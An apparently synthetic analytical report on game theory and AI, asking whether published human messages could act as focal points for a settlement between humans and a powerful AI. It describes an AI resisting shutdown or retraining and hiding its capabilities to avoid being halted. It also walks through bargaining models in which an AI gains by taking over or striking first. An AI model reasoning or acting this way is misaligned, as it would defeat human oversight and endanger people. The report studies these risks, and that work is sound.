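# Human-written messages as focal points for coordination between AI and humanity

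## What a focal point is, and the idea of writing one for a future AI

A focal point, often called a "Schelling point", is an outcome that people settle on, out of several that would serve them, because it stands out and each of them expects the others to expect it. The idea comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling. In his best-known example, from *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960), he told people that they had to meet someone in New York, without having agreed on a place and without being able to communicate, and that the other person had been told the same. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. They also had to guess the minute, and nearly all of them chose noon. Two people guessing at random among the day's 1,440 minutes would almost never pick the same one.

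Schelling called his sample unscientific, and thought its location in New Haven, Connecticut, might explain why people chose Grand Central. In *Thomas Schelling* (2005), an interview with Aaron Steelman, he added that many of the respondents were students. In the 1950s, most students in New England attended single-sex colleges, and couples met in New York, where their trains arrived at Grand Central. Later students almost never gave that answer when he asked them the same question. The station's salience, meaning how much it stood out from the alternatives, had come from habits the respondents shared, and it was lost once students no longer had those habits.

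People can't reliably coordinate on a prominent thing if several others are equally prominent. Schelling gave some people a map with one house and many crossroads and asked them to find each other. The eleven who went to the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each went to a different one.

### Equilibria, conventions and public knowledge

Two cars approach each other on a narrow road, and each driver can keep left or keep right. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise they crash. Each safe combination is an equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each party, where no party gains by changing its choice alone. Each is also self-enforcing, because a driver does best by keeping to it as long as the other driver does, even without police. This is a coordination problem, a situation with more than one equilibrium in which the parties do badly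 if they aim at different ones.

Long ago, most countries settled which side of the road to drive on by convention. A convention is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, even though a different one would also have worked. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis of the idea in *Convention* (1969), which built on Schelling's work and explained conventions by people's expectations of each other. For example, each driver keeps right because they expect other drivers to.

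His definition also requires common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) uses an example to show how this differs from everyone simply knowing. Every student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. When one of them says aloud that the instructor will be late again, the students learn nothing new about the instructor, but they do learn that the others know too.

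That matters because what I should do depends on what I think you will do, which depends on what you think I will do. In practice, nobody needs to follow this reasoning all the way or be certain. Lewis worked out how confident a person must be that others will do their part before it makes sense to do his own. Where the two equilibria are equally good and every mismatch is equally bad, as with the drivers, any confidence above 50 per cent is enough. In some of his other examples, where a mismatch on one side is far worse, the threshold is 90 per cent. Anything that coordinates people has to raise their confidence above a threshold like these.

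Talk can create a focal point even when nothing backs it up. Suppose a bystander with no authority shouts "keep right!" and each driver can see that the other has heard. This is cheap talk, a message that is free to send, binds nobody and changes no payoffs (what each party gets from an outcome). Each driver now has a reason to keep right, provided he thinks the other will too. If each expects the other to ignore the shout, neither has any reason to follow it.

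### When each side wants the other to give way

Drivers don't care which side of the road they all use, but humans and a powerful AI might care a great deal about the terms on which they live together. The usual model for such conflicts is the hawk/dove game, also known as Chicken, in which two parties, A and B, want the same thing and each can insist on having it or yield. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

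| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **A insists** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

If B insists, A gets 0 by yielding and −1 by insisting, so A should yield. If B yields, A gets 1 by yielding and 2 by insisting, so A should insist. The same goes for B. The game therefore has two pure equilibria (ones in which nobody chooses at random): A insists and B yields, or B insists and A yields. Each party prefers the one in which the other yields, but if both insist, they both get −1.

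The even-handed result in the top left corner, where both sides yield, is not an equilibrium, because either side can raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by insisting while the other yields. So in a single round of this game, neither side would have a reason to keep to a public recommendation that both yield. Public advice can help the parties choose among equilibria, but it cannot make another outcome an equilibrium.

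A's best choice depends on *p*, the probability A gives to B's insisting. Insisting brings A an average of 2(1 − *p*) − *p*, or 2 − 3*p*, and yielding brings 1 − *p*, so A should insist if *p* is below one half and yield if it is above. If something leads A to think that B will probably yield, and B to think that A will probably insist, they will reach an equilibrium even though the payoffs haven't changed. Otherwise, they may fall back on a third, "mixed" equilibrium in which each insists half the time. They then clash in a quarter of cases and average 0.5 each. If they instead use a coin toss they can both see to decide who insists, each averages 1. Neither can gain by ignoring the result, since the player assigned to yield would cause a clash by insisting.

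A coin helps because the payoffs give the players no way to choose between the equilibria. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) explains that swapping the two players in a closely related game leaves it unchanged, so working out best responses will never pick one equilibrium over the other. Something that standard theory treats as irrelevant, such as the name of a player or an option, has to break the tie. *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (McAdams and Nadler, 2005) found that a third party's cheap talk could do so in a laboratory hawk/dove game.

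Lewis would not have called hawk/dove a coordination problem. He required equilibria in which nobody would be better off if any one player, himself or another, had acted differently. In hawk/dove, the party that yields would be better off if the other had yielded too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) notes that the game has no equilibrium of the kind Lewis required. It is a coordination problem in the looser sense, though an odd one, because one way of failing to coordinate, where both yield, does no immediate harm.

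### Letters to a future AI

People have already written to future AI systems, hoping to influence how those systems behave. They reason that an AI that learns from public text, or tries to improve itself, will probably read what humans have written about AI.

The longest of these letters, Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), is meant mainly for an unfriendly AI, such as a "paperclip maximizer" that cares only about making paperclips. Turchin offers around forty arguments that sparing humanity would serve even an AI like that. He argues, for example, that killing everyone is irreversible and the AI might come to regret it, that the AI might be living in a simulation whose owners are testing how it treats humans, and that the atoms in human bodies are worth next to nothing to it. He regards the letter as a last resort, for when every better safeguard has failed, and guesses that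 publishing it improves humanity's chances of survival by roughly one per cent.

The other two letters are an original and its revision. James D. Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander F. Miller posted *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong in 2023, and Chakrabarti (2025) reworked it as an *Epistle to the Successor*. Both argue that keeping humans alive preserves options, that respecting property would make other powerful agents more willing to trade, that extraterrestrials might judge an AI by how it had treated its makers, and that sparing humanity would require very little of the AI. Chakrabarti extends the appeal to the ecosystem humanity depends on, and adds that human culture is a way of thinking that an AI might find complementary to its own.

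Nearly all of this consists of reasons, and an AI that could write a better version of the letter does not gain much from receiving it. The writers see this difficulty. Turchin tells the AI to imagine every possible reason for preserving humans and to act accordingly. He concedes that it could imagine everything he wrote without reading it, but adds that to do so properly it would have to model his mind, so at least one human being would survive in digital form. Chakrabarti grants that the reader is probably "familiar with these arguments (and capable of refuting them)", and near the end invites it to come up with better ones.

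Turchin's best reply is that he is writing for a "Young AI", already above the human level but still far from its full powers. The letter took him a year of thought, so an AI thinking a hundred times faster would still need days to reach the same conclusions. Reading the letter would save it those days, which might be important, but the advantage would not last long.

Turchin gave another reply in the comments on his 2017 summary of *Message to Any Future AI*, where a reader had objected that arguments from someone so eager to survive are weak evidence. He answered that he was also promising to ask any future benevolent AI to run many simulations of rogue ones. An AI could not work out by thinking alone that someone had made this promise. It is an attempt at commitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an action so that others must adapt to it. It can work only if the AI believes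 him and changes its expectations about what will happen to it.

The letters say much less about what arrangement humans and AI should settle on. Turchin deliberately leaves the benevolence he asks for undefined, because he thinks any definition might go wrong. He offers only some hints about a minimum, which he does not want the AI to treat as strict rules. He estimates in one place that benevolence would take a millionth of the AI's resources, and in another that it would take less than a tenth of one per cent. These are estimates of what benevolence would need, not proposed shares, and an AI looking for a figure to settle on would find two. Chakrabarti comes closer to naming terms. He asks for a deferral, "perhaps for hundreds of human years", and for consultation with a reasonably large number of reflective humans, but two readers could easily disagree about whether an AI had complied.

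### Naming an outcome

Suppose an AI has found every argument in these letters, along with better ones, and accepts that it would do well to live alongside humans. It may still not know on what terms, just as a driver who knows that collisions are bad may not know which side of the road to drive on. If any of several arrangements would hold once both sides expected it, a public text that picks one might matter simply because humans said it publicly, even if the text contained no argument. In this report, "message" means a text in which humans publicly name an outcome for humans and AI to settle on.

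Schelling noticed something similar in ordinary negotiations. Fact-finding reports often help the two sides agree, and he thought this was due more to the specific suggestion in the report than to the facts. He also imagined a department store sign advising people who lose each other to meet at the information booth. There are no reasons on the sign, but a couple who both see it don't need any, and they would be foolish to hold out for a meeting place they liked better.

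An announcement can change what people do even when they all already know what it says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a well-known puzzle, set at a barbecue. Two of the diners have sauce on their faces. Nobody can see his own face, but everyone can see at least one messy face. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, and says he will keep ringing a bell until everyone who is messy has wiped his face. At the first ring, nobody moves. Each messy diner then reasons that if his own face were clean, the other messy diner would have seen no messy faces and would have wiped his own at the first ring. So both wipe their faces at the second ring. Without the announcement, neither would ever have done so, even though everyone could already see that someone was messy.

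The comparison is limited because the cook announced a fact, from which the rest followed logically, whereas a message announces a proposal. Publishing it can make it common knowledge that somebody made the proposal, but not that anyone will act on it. Turchin comes closest to this use of publicity in a passage about relations among AIs, where he hopes that they will all choose to cooperate because each will know that the others have read his article. But he describes their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating whatever the other does. There is therefore only one equilibrium, so a public suggestion can't help the parties choose among several. He has to add that an AI might regard its own choice as determining the choices of other AIs that reason as it does.

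For a message to work between humans and an AI, there must be more than one possible equilibrium, and the AI must be unable to work out from the situation alone which one both sides will choose. A suggestion alone must be able to change behaviour even where interests conflict, and each side must expect the other to follow it. The message must also name a definite outcome that each side would do best to keep to as long as the other does, as some existing proposals for dividing resources are meant to do. These conditions must hold even though a far more capable party might insist on the outcome it likes best.

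## When humans and an AI would have something to coordinate on

A public suggestion can settle a hawk/dove game because each side would rather yield than fight. If the AI would rather fight than yield, the suggestion won't change what it does. In the table below, the AI replaces A and humanity replaces B. The payoffs are the same as before, except that a fight now gives the AI 0.5 instead of −1.

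| | Humans yield | Humans insist |
|---|---|---|
| **AI yields** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **AI insists** | 2, 0 | 0.5, −1 |

If humans yield, the AI gets 2 by insisting and 1 by yielding. If humans insist, the AI gets 0.5 by insisting and 0 by yielding. Insisting is its best choice either way. Humans can work this out, and they do better to yield and get 0 than to fight and get −1, so the only equilibrium is for the AI to insist and humans to yield. A message asking the AI to yield would be a request for an outcome that isn't an equilibrium, and humans would learn nothing new from a message asking them to yield. McAdams and Nadler accept this limit on their theory, acknowledging that the game has a single equilibrium and no element of coordination if one party wants the prize badly enough or expects to lose little by fighting.

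The second equilibrium disappears when the AI's payoff from a fight rises above 0, but the AI becomes harder to influence well before that. If its payoff from a fight is −1, it should yield when it thinks humans are more than 50 per cent likely to insist. If the payoff is −0.1, that threshold rises to about 91 per cent. Both equilibria still exist at that point, but a text would have to make the AI nearly certain that humans would insist.

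If a fight brought humans 0.5 as well, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would insist even though both would be better off if both yielded. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that humans and AIs are likely to be in this position by default, even if the AIs have only moderate power. Humans have reason to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals they dislike, the AI has reason to resist, and current law doesn't protect an AI that chooses not to. If they are right, a message can't help until something changes the payoffs. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts and own property, so that both sides would lose ongoing trade if they fought.

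Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, reaches a similar conclusion. In this model, an AI receives a steady reward for as long as it runs, but humans might shut it down at any step. It can end that risk by taking over, at a one-off loss of reward. For example, if an AI values the next step's reward at 99 per cent of the present one's and faces a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per step, it gains by taking over unless it would lose more than about 49 steps' worth of reward by doing so. Saklakov proves that no stable peaceful equilibrium exists if the AI would be no worse off for attempting a takeover. If it would be worse off, peace can be an equilibrium. Saklakov compares the situation to a game with two equilibria, one peaceful and one in which each side attacks.

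Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which may make it look more tempting than it is. The model also holds the shutdown risk fixed, although that risk depends on what humans decide. If the risk is zero, the same formula makes a takeover a small loss for the AI, even with the cost of carrying it out set to zero. So whether a peaceful equilibrium exists may depend partly on what the AI expects humans to do. A public text might affect that expectation if the AI had reason to believe it.

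### The range of possible deals

The hawk/dove game leaves out most of the deals two parties could make. An AI that would rather fight than get nothing may still prefer a large share to a fight. *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (Goldstein, 2025) takes a bargaining model that political scientists use to explain why states usually avoid war but sometimes fight, and applies it to AI.

In the model, two parties dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes whatever survives. Let *p* now stand for the AI's chance of winning, and *d* for the share of the pot that fighting destroys. If they fight, the AI gets *p*(1 − *d*) on average and humans get (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

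Suppose someone proposes giving the AI a share *x* and humans the rest. The AI does at least as well as by fighting if *x* is at least *p*(1 − *d*). Humans do at least as well as by fighting if 1 − *x* is at least (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which means *x* can be at most 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The bargaining range, the set of divisions that both parties prefer to fighting, lies between these two limits and has width *d*.

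Goldstein mistakenly gives the upper limit, the most humans would concede, as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which is what they could expect from a fight. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006), a political scientist's account of the same model, confirms the corrected version. By not fighting, the two sides save the amount that fighting would have destroyed.

| AI's chance of winning | Share a fight destroys | Least the AI would accept | Most humans would concede | What this leaves humans |
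|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.931 | 0.951 | 0.049 to 0.069 |

The AI's chance of winning a fight determines which deals both sides would prefer to fighting, and the destructiveness of the fight determines how wide that range of deals is. A stronger AI would demand more, but its strength alone would not narrow the range. The range narrows when the AI can win without much destruction.

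Any division inside the range can be an equilibrium. Suppose each side demands a share, and they fight if the demands add up to more than 1. In the first case in the table, if humans demand half, the AI does best to demand the other half, since demanding more would start a fight worth only 0.4 to it. The same reasoning works for a split of 0.45 and 0.55, or any other in the range, so the payoffs don't determine which split the parties will reach. A focal point could determine it, although Goldstein discusses focal points mainly as a way of limiting wars.

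This depends on how the two sides bargain. In Powell's simplest version, one state makes a single offer, which the other can accept or answer with war. The only deal that results is one in which the state making the offer concedes just enough to prevent a war and keeps everything else that peace saves. If an AI could put itself in the position of making that offer, the two sides would not need a message to help them choose between deals.

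At most, a message can settle who gets the share that fighting would destroy, which is 2 per cent of the pot in the last row of the table. If a message proposed an equal split, the AI would have to accept 50 per cent when it could expect 93.1 per cent from a fight. Still, 2 per cent of everything might matter a great deal to humans. The best deal available to them gives them 6.9 per cent of the pot, about 40 per cent more than the 4.9 per cent they get from the worst.

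The two sides must also roughly agree on how likely each is to win a fight. Suppose that in the last case the AI puts its chance at 95 per cent and humans put it at 90. The AI would accept no less than 0.931 of the pot, but humans would concede no more than 0.902, so no deal suits both. When a fight would destroy 2 per cent of the pot, this happens if the AI's estimate of its own chances is more than about two percentage points above the humans' estimate. When a fight would destroy 20 per cent, the estimates must differ by more than 25 points to rule out a deal.

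Goldstein gives several reasons to expect large gaps. An AI's test scores do not translate into odds of winning a war, and nobody has fought such a war before. Either side may bluff. Many people might also assume that an AI will always obey, and so take victory for granted.

### How little it would cost to spare humanity

Turchin estimates that housing all of humanity in space would take about 100 billion tons of material, or roughly ten tons per person. That is less than one part in 100 billion of the solid matter an AI could easily use in the inner solar system. He calls this the price of human atoms, though the figure is the mass of the habitat.

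This figure can be put into the bargaining model, with all of that matter as the pot. Even an AI certain to win would do better to leave humans their habitat than to fight, as long as fighting would destroy more than one part in 100 billion of the pot. If a fight would destroy 2 per cent, the AI would lose at least two billion times as much by fighting as by leaving humans their habitat. Neither Goldstein nor Turchin makes this comparison, and it is only arithmetic on two very simplified models.

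The arithmetic suggests that human survival could fit into an extremely narrow bargaining range, but it does not show that an AI would choose to spare anyone. If the AI is certain to win, humans can expect nothing from a fight, so an outcome in which they get nothing is also in the range, at its edge. The arithmetic also does not show that the AI would lose at least as much by fighting as by sparing humans. An AI able to kill everyone quietly might lose almost nothing by doing so, in which case giving up even a tiny amount to spare them would leave it worse off.

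The answer also depends on what humans ask for. Turchin estimates that the Earth makes up about half of the easily available solid matter. If only mass mattered, an AI certain to win would leave humans the whole planet only if a fight would destroy at least half of the resources at stake. But he points out that the Earth's gravity makes it harder to mine than the asteroids, so its mass overstates its value.

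Turchin thinks human bodies would be worth more to an AI at an early stage, because they would be a convenient source of fuel and building material. He also thinks such an AI would worry much more about humans switching it off, which he guesses would be a billion times worse for it than going without their atoms. An estimate of what those atoms are worth leaves out this stronger reason to fight humans.

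Survival is also a low standard. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks what it would take for humans to be at least as well off as they were before AI. In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about humans would leave them resources only because it needs what they supply or because they could hurt it. If it would lose 10 per cent of its output without their cooperation and another 5 per cent in a conflict, it would leave them at most 15 per cent of resources. Once it no longer needs them, it would leave them at most 5 per cent, which is the same limit that the bargaining model gives for an AI certain to win.

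Humans might need less than that, because AI could make their resources more productive. In the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, if AI makes resources in human hands ten times as productive, humans need a tenth of the total to be as well off as before. But if the AI would lose only 2 per cent in a conflict, humans' resources would have to become more than fifty times as productive. That 2 per cent would probably also shrink as the AI's output grew, because the damage is measured relative to everything the AI can produce. If humans can destroy 2 units of output, an AI producing 100 units could lose 2 per cent, while one producing 10,000 could lose only 0.02 per cent.

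An AI that cared about humans would concede more to them than one that didn't. A deal with an AI that didn't care about them could be better for both sides than fighting and still leave humans worse off than if they had never built it.

### Why rising power undermines a deal

Suppose the AI has an even chance of winning a fight that would destroy 20 per cent of the pot, and both sides settle on the equal split that a public text proposed. The split is self-enforcing because each side would expect only 40 per cent of the original pot from a fight. If the AI's chance of winning later rises to 95 per cent, it can expect 76 per cent from a fight. The equal split is then outside the bargaining range, and the AI has no reason to keep to it, however prominent the text is.

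Humans could foresee this. If they fight today, they can expect 0.4, but after the shift, the most they could get from a deal is 0.24. Fighting now would lock in the better odds, because in this model the winner keeps the pot permanently. If humans care enough about the long run, they are better off fighting immediately, even if the AI offers them the entire pot until the shift. The AI can also predict this and, as Goldstein points out, might strike first. War can break out even though on any given day there is a deal that both sides would prefer, because the AI will be stronger later and can't credibly promise to keep today's terms.

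Powell works out how large a shift in power has to be to prevent a deal. If the AI's chance of winning will rise by *D*, a fight destroys a share *d* of the pot, and both sides are patient enough, humans prefer to fight now whenever *D*(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. When a fight destroys 20 per cent of the pot, the rise must be more than 25 percentage points. When it destroys 2 per cent, a rise of slightly more than two points is enough.

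Gradual change is less dangerous, because the two sides can adjust the terms as they go. Goldstein doubts that AI capabilities will grow gradually. More data and computing power reliably improve AI systems, some abilities have appeared suddenly as systems grew, and AI may increasingly do the work of improving AI. He proposes limiting how fast these capabilities grow.

Some of the terms people would most like to write down would themselves shift power. Goldstein's examples are an AI's right to improve itself and a human right to switch it off. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since permitting a little of it means permitting a small shift in power. Powell's results leave slightly more room for compromise. When states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger, they can avoid war through a series of small concessions if each one only slightly changes the odds of winning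 a war. This can fail when the territory is something like a mountain pass, where one concession changes the odds abruptly. Limits on self-improvement might allow small steps, but an off-switch that either works or doesn't is more like the mountain pass.

### When these conditions could hold

Goldstein restricts his analysis to AI with "human-level power", by which he means a wide middle range of abilities. Much weaker systems would pose little risk. For much stronger ones, the bargaining model would be as pointless as it is for people stepping on ant-hills. As the gap in power grows, the stronger side loses less and less from conflict, so in the model *d* approaches zero and the bargaining range closes.

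There is also nothing to coordinate on when the AI is weak. If humans can shut it down with almost no losses, insisting is their best choice whatever the AI does, and they don't need a message to work that out. There is something to coordinate on only after humans can no longer defeat the AI without heavy losses and before it can defeat them without heavy losses of its own. At any point in that period, a serious disagreement about the odds, or an expected jump in the AI's power, could remove the opportunity.

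This period would end sooner for some proposals than for others. A request for a tenth of all resources stops being workable once the AI can win while losing less than a tenth. A request for only Turchin's habitat could remain workable for much longer, because refusing it would make sense only once the AI could win while losing almost nothing.

How long the period lasts depends partly on how long AI needs people to make its chips, supply its power and do other work for it. Mohseni recommends tracking this dependence as well as what AI can do, and binding AI to future terms while humans can still halt its development. But humans may not know how much time they have. Mohseni shows that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, capable AIs have a reason to hide their abilities, even if they share human goals. Hiding them would also make it harder for the two sides to agree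 about who would win a conflict.

Turchin's "Young AI", which has started to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent, could belong in this period. It would have more to lose from a fight than a later system, so a deal would be more attractive to it. It would also have more reason to fear that humans would switch it off.

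## What an AI could and could not work out without reading the message

Even when several settlements would hold, a message is unnecessary if both sides can work out which one they will choose. A very capable AI can work out a great deal, but some choices do not follow from the facts of the situation, however long anyone thinks about them.

### Dividing a square field

Suppose humans hold the south-west corner of a square field of resources, equally valuable throughout, and an AI holds the north-east corner. A north–south line through the middle would give humans the western half and the AI the eastern half. An east–west line would give humans the southern half and the AI the northern half. Each side has to send out its machines without consulting the other. If both use the same line, each gets a half, worth 1. If humans take the western half and the AI takes the northern half, they fight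 over the north-west quarter and get 0 each. In the other mismatch, they fight over the south-east quarter and also get 0 each. It is therefore an equilibrium for both sides to use the north–south line, and another for both to use the east–west line.

Flipping the field over the diagonal that joins the two occupied corners leaves humans in the south-west, the AI in the north-east and all the payoffs the same, but it turns the north–south line into the east–west line. So if the AI has an argument for the north–south line that uses only the shape of the field, the positions of the two sides and the payoffs, the same argument supports the east–west line equally well. More intelligence won't help, because this is true of any argument from those facts. The best either side can do is pick at random, so they match half the time and average 0.5 each.

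Suppose humans publish a text that names the north–south line. The payoffs stay the same, but the flip now changes which line humans named, so there is a reason to choose the north–south line that does not apply equally to the other. As with the bystander's shout of "keep right!", this reason counts only if each side expects the other to act on it.

A third line, along the diagonal from north-west to south-east, would also split the field equally. The flip leaves this line where it is, so no other line is equivalent to it. Suppose a diagonal border costs more to maintain, so that each side gets 0.9 from it. Both sides could still settle on it without a message, because a certain 0.9 is better than an even chance of 1. A message naming the north–south line would then be worth only 0.1 to each side, instead of 0.5. A message can add less when the parties could have done better without it.

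No real territory is this uniform. An AI would find ore deposits, slopes and old survey marks that distinguish one line from the other, but a difference helps only if humans notice it too and expect the AI to use it. *On the Role of Non-equilibrium Focal Points as Coordination Devices* (Bosch-Domènech and Vriend, 2008) cites other economists' question about whether an option that is red but not square is more prominent than one that is square but not red. It also quotes Schelling's answer to the general problem, that "any key that is mutually recognized as the key becomes the key".

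One experiment shows how hard it is to make options interchangeable. The researchers gave pairs of students a grid with 30 equilibria, each paying both players 100 points, while any mismatch paid nothing. To remove accidental clues, they left the options unlabelled, put a border of zeros around the grid, and rotated and mirrored it between sessions. They also ran a version with no intended clue, to check whether they had missed any. In the other versions, they lowered the payoff in one of the 100-point cells to 46, 87 or 99. That cell was no longer an equilibrium, since either player could get 100 by moving away alone, but it was the only one that looked different. It helped players coordinate, either on that cell or on a few equilibria related to it.

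### Agents that have never met

Machine-learning researchers study a version of this problem called zero-shot coordination, in which separately trained agents must cooperate the first time they meet, without agreeing on anything beforehand. Game-playing agents usually train by self-play, practising with copies of themselves. The copies can settle on any habit that works, but an agent trained separately will not know that habit.

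*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with ten levers. Two players each pull a lever and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine and score 1 with their training partners, but they fail with agents from other training runs. Two strangers choosing among the nine at random would average only 0.11, so they should both pull the 0.9 lever, which, like the diagonal border, is slightly worse than the alternatives but the only one of its kind.

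Their method, other-play, trains an agent with a partner whose options have been randomly relabelled in ways that leave the game unchanged. A habit such as "always pull the third lever" stops working, leaving only strategies that work however the options are labelled. They tested it on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on hints from their partners. The top score is 25, and swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged. One type of self-play agent averaged 24.0 with its training partner but 2.5 with separately trained partners. In one mismatched pair, an agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second". Other-play raised the average score with separately trained partners to 15.3, and to 22.1 when the agents also practised predicting which cards were playable.

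Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The test was small, but it suggests that removing arbitrary habits makes an agent easier for people to work with as well.

Other-play finds what strangers can work out from the structure of a game alone. Hu and colleagues point out that Schelling's meeting places depended on meaningful names for the options and on a shared background. They deliberately left such names out, but a message would supply them.

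Even agents trained this way cannot always work out from a game's structure which plan to follow. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-round game in which two players each choose one of two levers. In each round they gain a point if their choices match and lose a point if they don't, and after the first round each player sees what the other chose. If they matched, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. Each plan yields an average total of 0.5 points, and other-play treats them as equally good. But if one player repeats and the other switches, a match in the first round guarantees a mismatch in the second, and the average total falls to −0.5.

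Both sides in the square field still face a similar choice after humans publish their text. They could both use the line it names or both use the line it doesn't name. Neither rule gives a better payoff. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that a shared preference for simplicity could justify repeating rather than switching, and the same preference would favour doing what a message proposes over doing the opposite.

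Treutlein and colleagues' general remedy is a tie-breaking function, which ranks the strategies that other-play leaves tied. In their experiments, the rankings came from a neural network with random settings. The rankings had no meaning, but they worked because every agent used the same network, and scores between separately trained agents rose close to the best possible. The researchers note that a central authority could recommend an arbitrary tie-breaker to everyone, even where the agents can't train together. A message would do something very similar. They were dissatisfied with this answer to their own problem because zero-shot coordination is meant to work without arbitrary agreements, a requirement that doesn't apply to a message. A more serious difference from the case of a message is that their agents shared every reward, so none of them had a reason to reject the recommendation.

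Other-play needs someone to list a game's symmetries in advance, but *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes agents that learn symmetries through interaction and coordinate better as a result. A capable AI might therefore discover for itself which options are interchangeable, and so where reasoning alone cannot tell it which to choose.

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) starts with a game in which two agents must pick the same card out of five. Once other-play has removed habits such as "always pick green", the agents have no basis for choosing. The researchers gave them seven rounds of pointing at cards before the final private choice, and let each see where the other's attention was. These agents coordinated with unfamiliar partners better than the alternatives did, in this game and in two harder ones. Parties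 who can signal to each other when they need to coordinate may be able to break a tie without a text written in advance. A message written beforehand would matter more if humans and the AI had to act before they could talk, or if their talks broke down.

Unlike the earlier agents, language models know what words usually mean. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested whether this knowledge helps. In one of their games, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch on a light as a free signal, or pay 5 to let Bob see the animal. A right guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses them 10, so paying guarantees them a net gain of 5. The light is a better choice only if Alice is more than 75 per cent sure that Bob will read it as she intends.

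Many of the models used the light anyway. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took "on" to mean cat, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 treated dog as the natural meaning. Some smaller models correctly chose the safe option. More reasoning did not reliably help, and GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. It paid to show the animal only about 5 per cent of the time, down from about 75 per cent, and instead switched on the light whichever animal it saw.

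Hayler and colleagues then gave the models a shared text of general principles for coordinating with strangers, and the models consistently took the safe 5. They could have earned 10 with a text stating that "on" means cat, provided both followed it. Parties can learn from general advice that they have no convention, but they need a specific proposal to establish one.

### What skill and observation can supply

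An agent can also learn a convention by watching people who already have one. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, trained groups of ten simulated drivers to reach their destinations without colliding. Across 20 training runs, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right, and a driver from one kind of group did badly in the other. But if a new driver saw 20 examples of a group's behaviour during training, it learned that group's convention. Twenty examples were far too few to learn to drive by imitation, but they were enough here because practice had taught the agent everything except which side to use.

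In another of their tests, a speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to, using any of 20 symbols. There are 6,840 ways to assign a different symbol to each landmark, so speakers and listeners that had trained separately rarely understood each other. Yet 13 yes-or-no answers would identify any of these codes. An agent can need very little information to learn which equilibrium to aim for, even when it could not have worked that out on its own.

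Observation can also lead agents to a better equilibrium than they would have found without it. In a hunting game, two agents could gather plants safely or try to catch a stag, which was worth more but required both of them. Agents that had seen examples of successful hunters often learned to hunt the stag, while those that trained together without examples never did.

Evidence that skill can't replace knowledge of a convention comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players often have to support one another's moves, and a supporting order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports. In the "no-press" version, they can't talk. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human game records. In a two-player variant, it beat top human players, with an average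 score of 78 per cent after a correction for luck. DORA did not need to know human conventions in this variant, because when two players have directly opposed interests, an equilibrium strategy is safe whichever equilibrium the opponent has learned.

The result was different in the seven-player game, where equally good players would each average 14.3 per cent. DORA scored 11 per cent when it played alone against six copies of SearchBot, a strong agent trained on human games. In the reverse test, SearchBot scored only 1.1 per cent against six copies of DORA. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a second DORA in the same way from a different random starting point. Each version scored only between 3 and 8 per cent when it played alone against six copies of the other, which a difference in skill would not explain. The likeliest explanation is that each had learned to play well within an equilibrium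 that outsiders did not know.

Human data changed which equilibrium training reached. An agent that began with a model of human play and improved through self-play scored 36.3 per cent when playing alone against six SearchBots, but only 3.2 per cent against six DORAs. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a later agent that also started from human play and stayed close to it throughout training.

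DORA had never seen a human game, a disadvantage that a future AI is unlikely to share. An AI that has read most of what humans have written will know human conventions, such as which side of the road people drive on. These experiments show that an agent can't get this knowledge from skill alone, but not that it needs a deliberate message to get it.

### Answers that need no shared history

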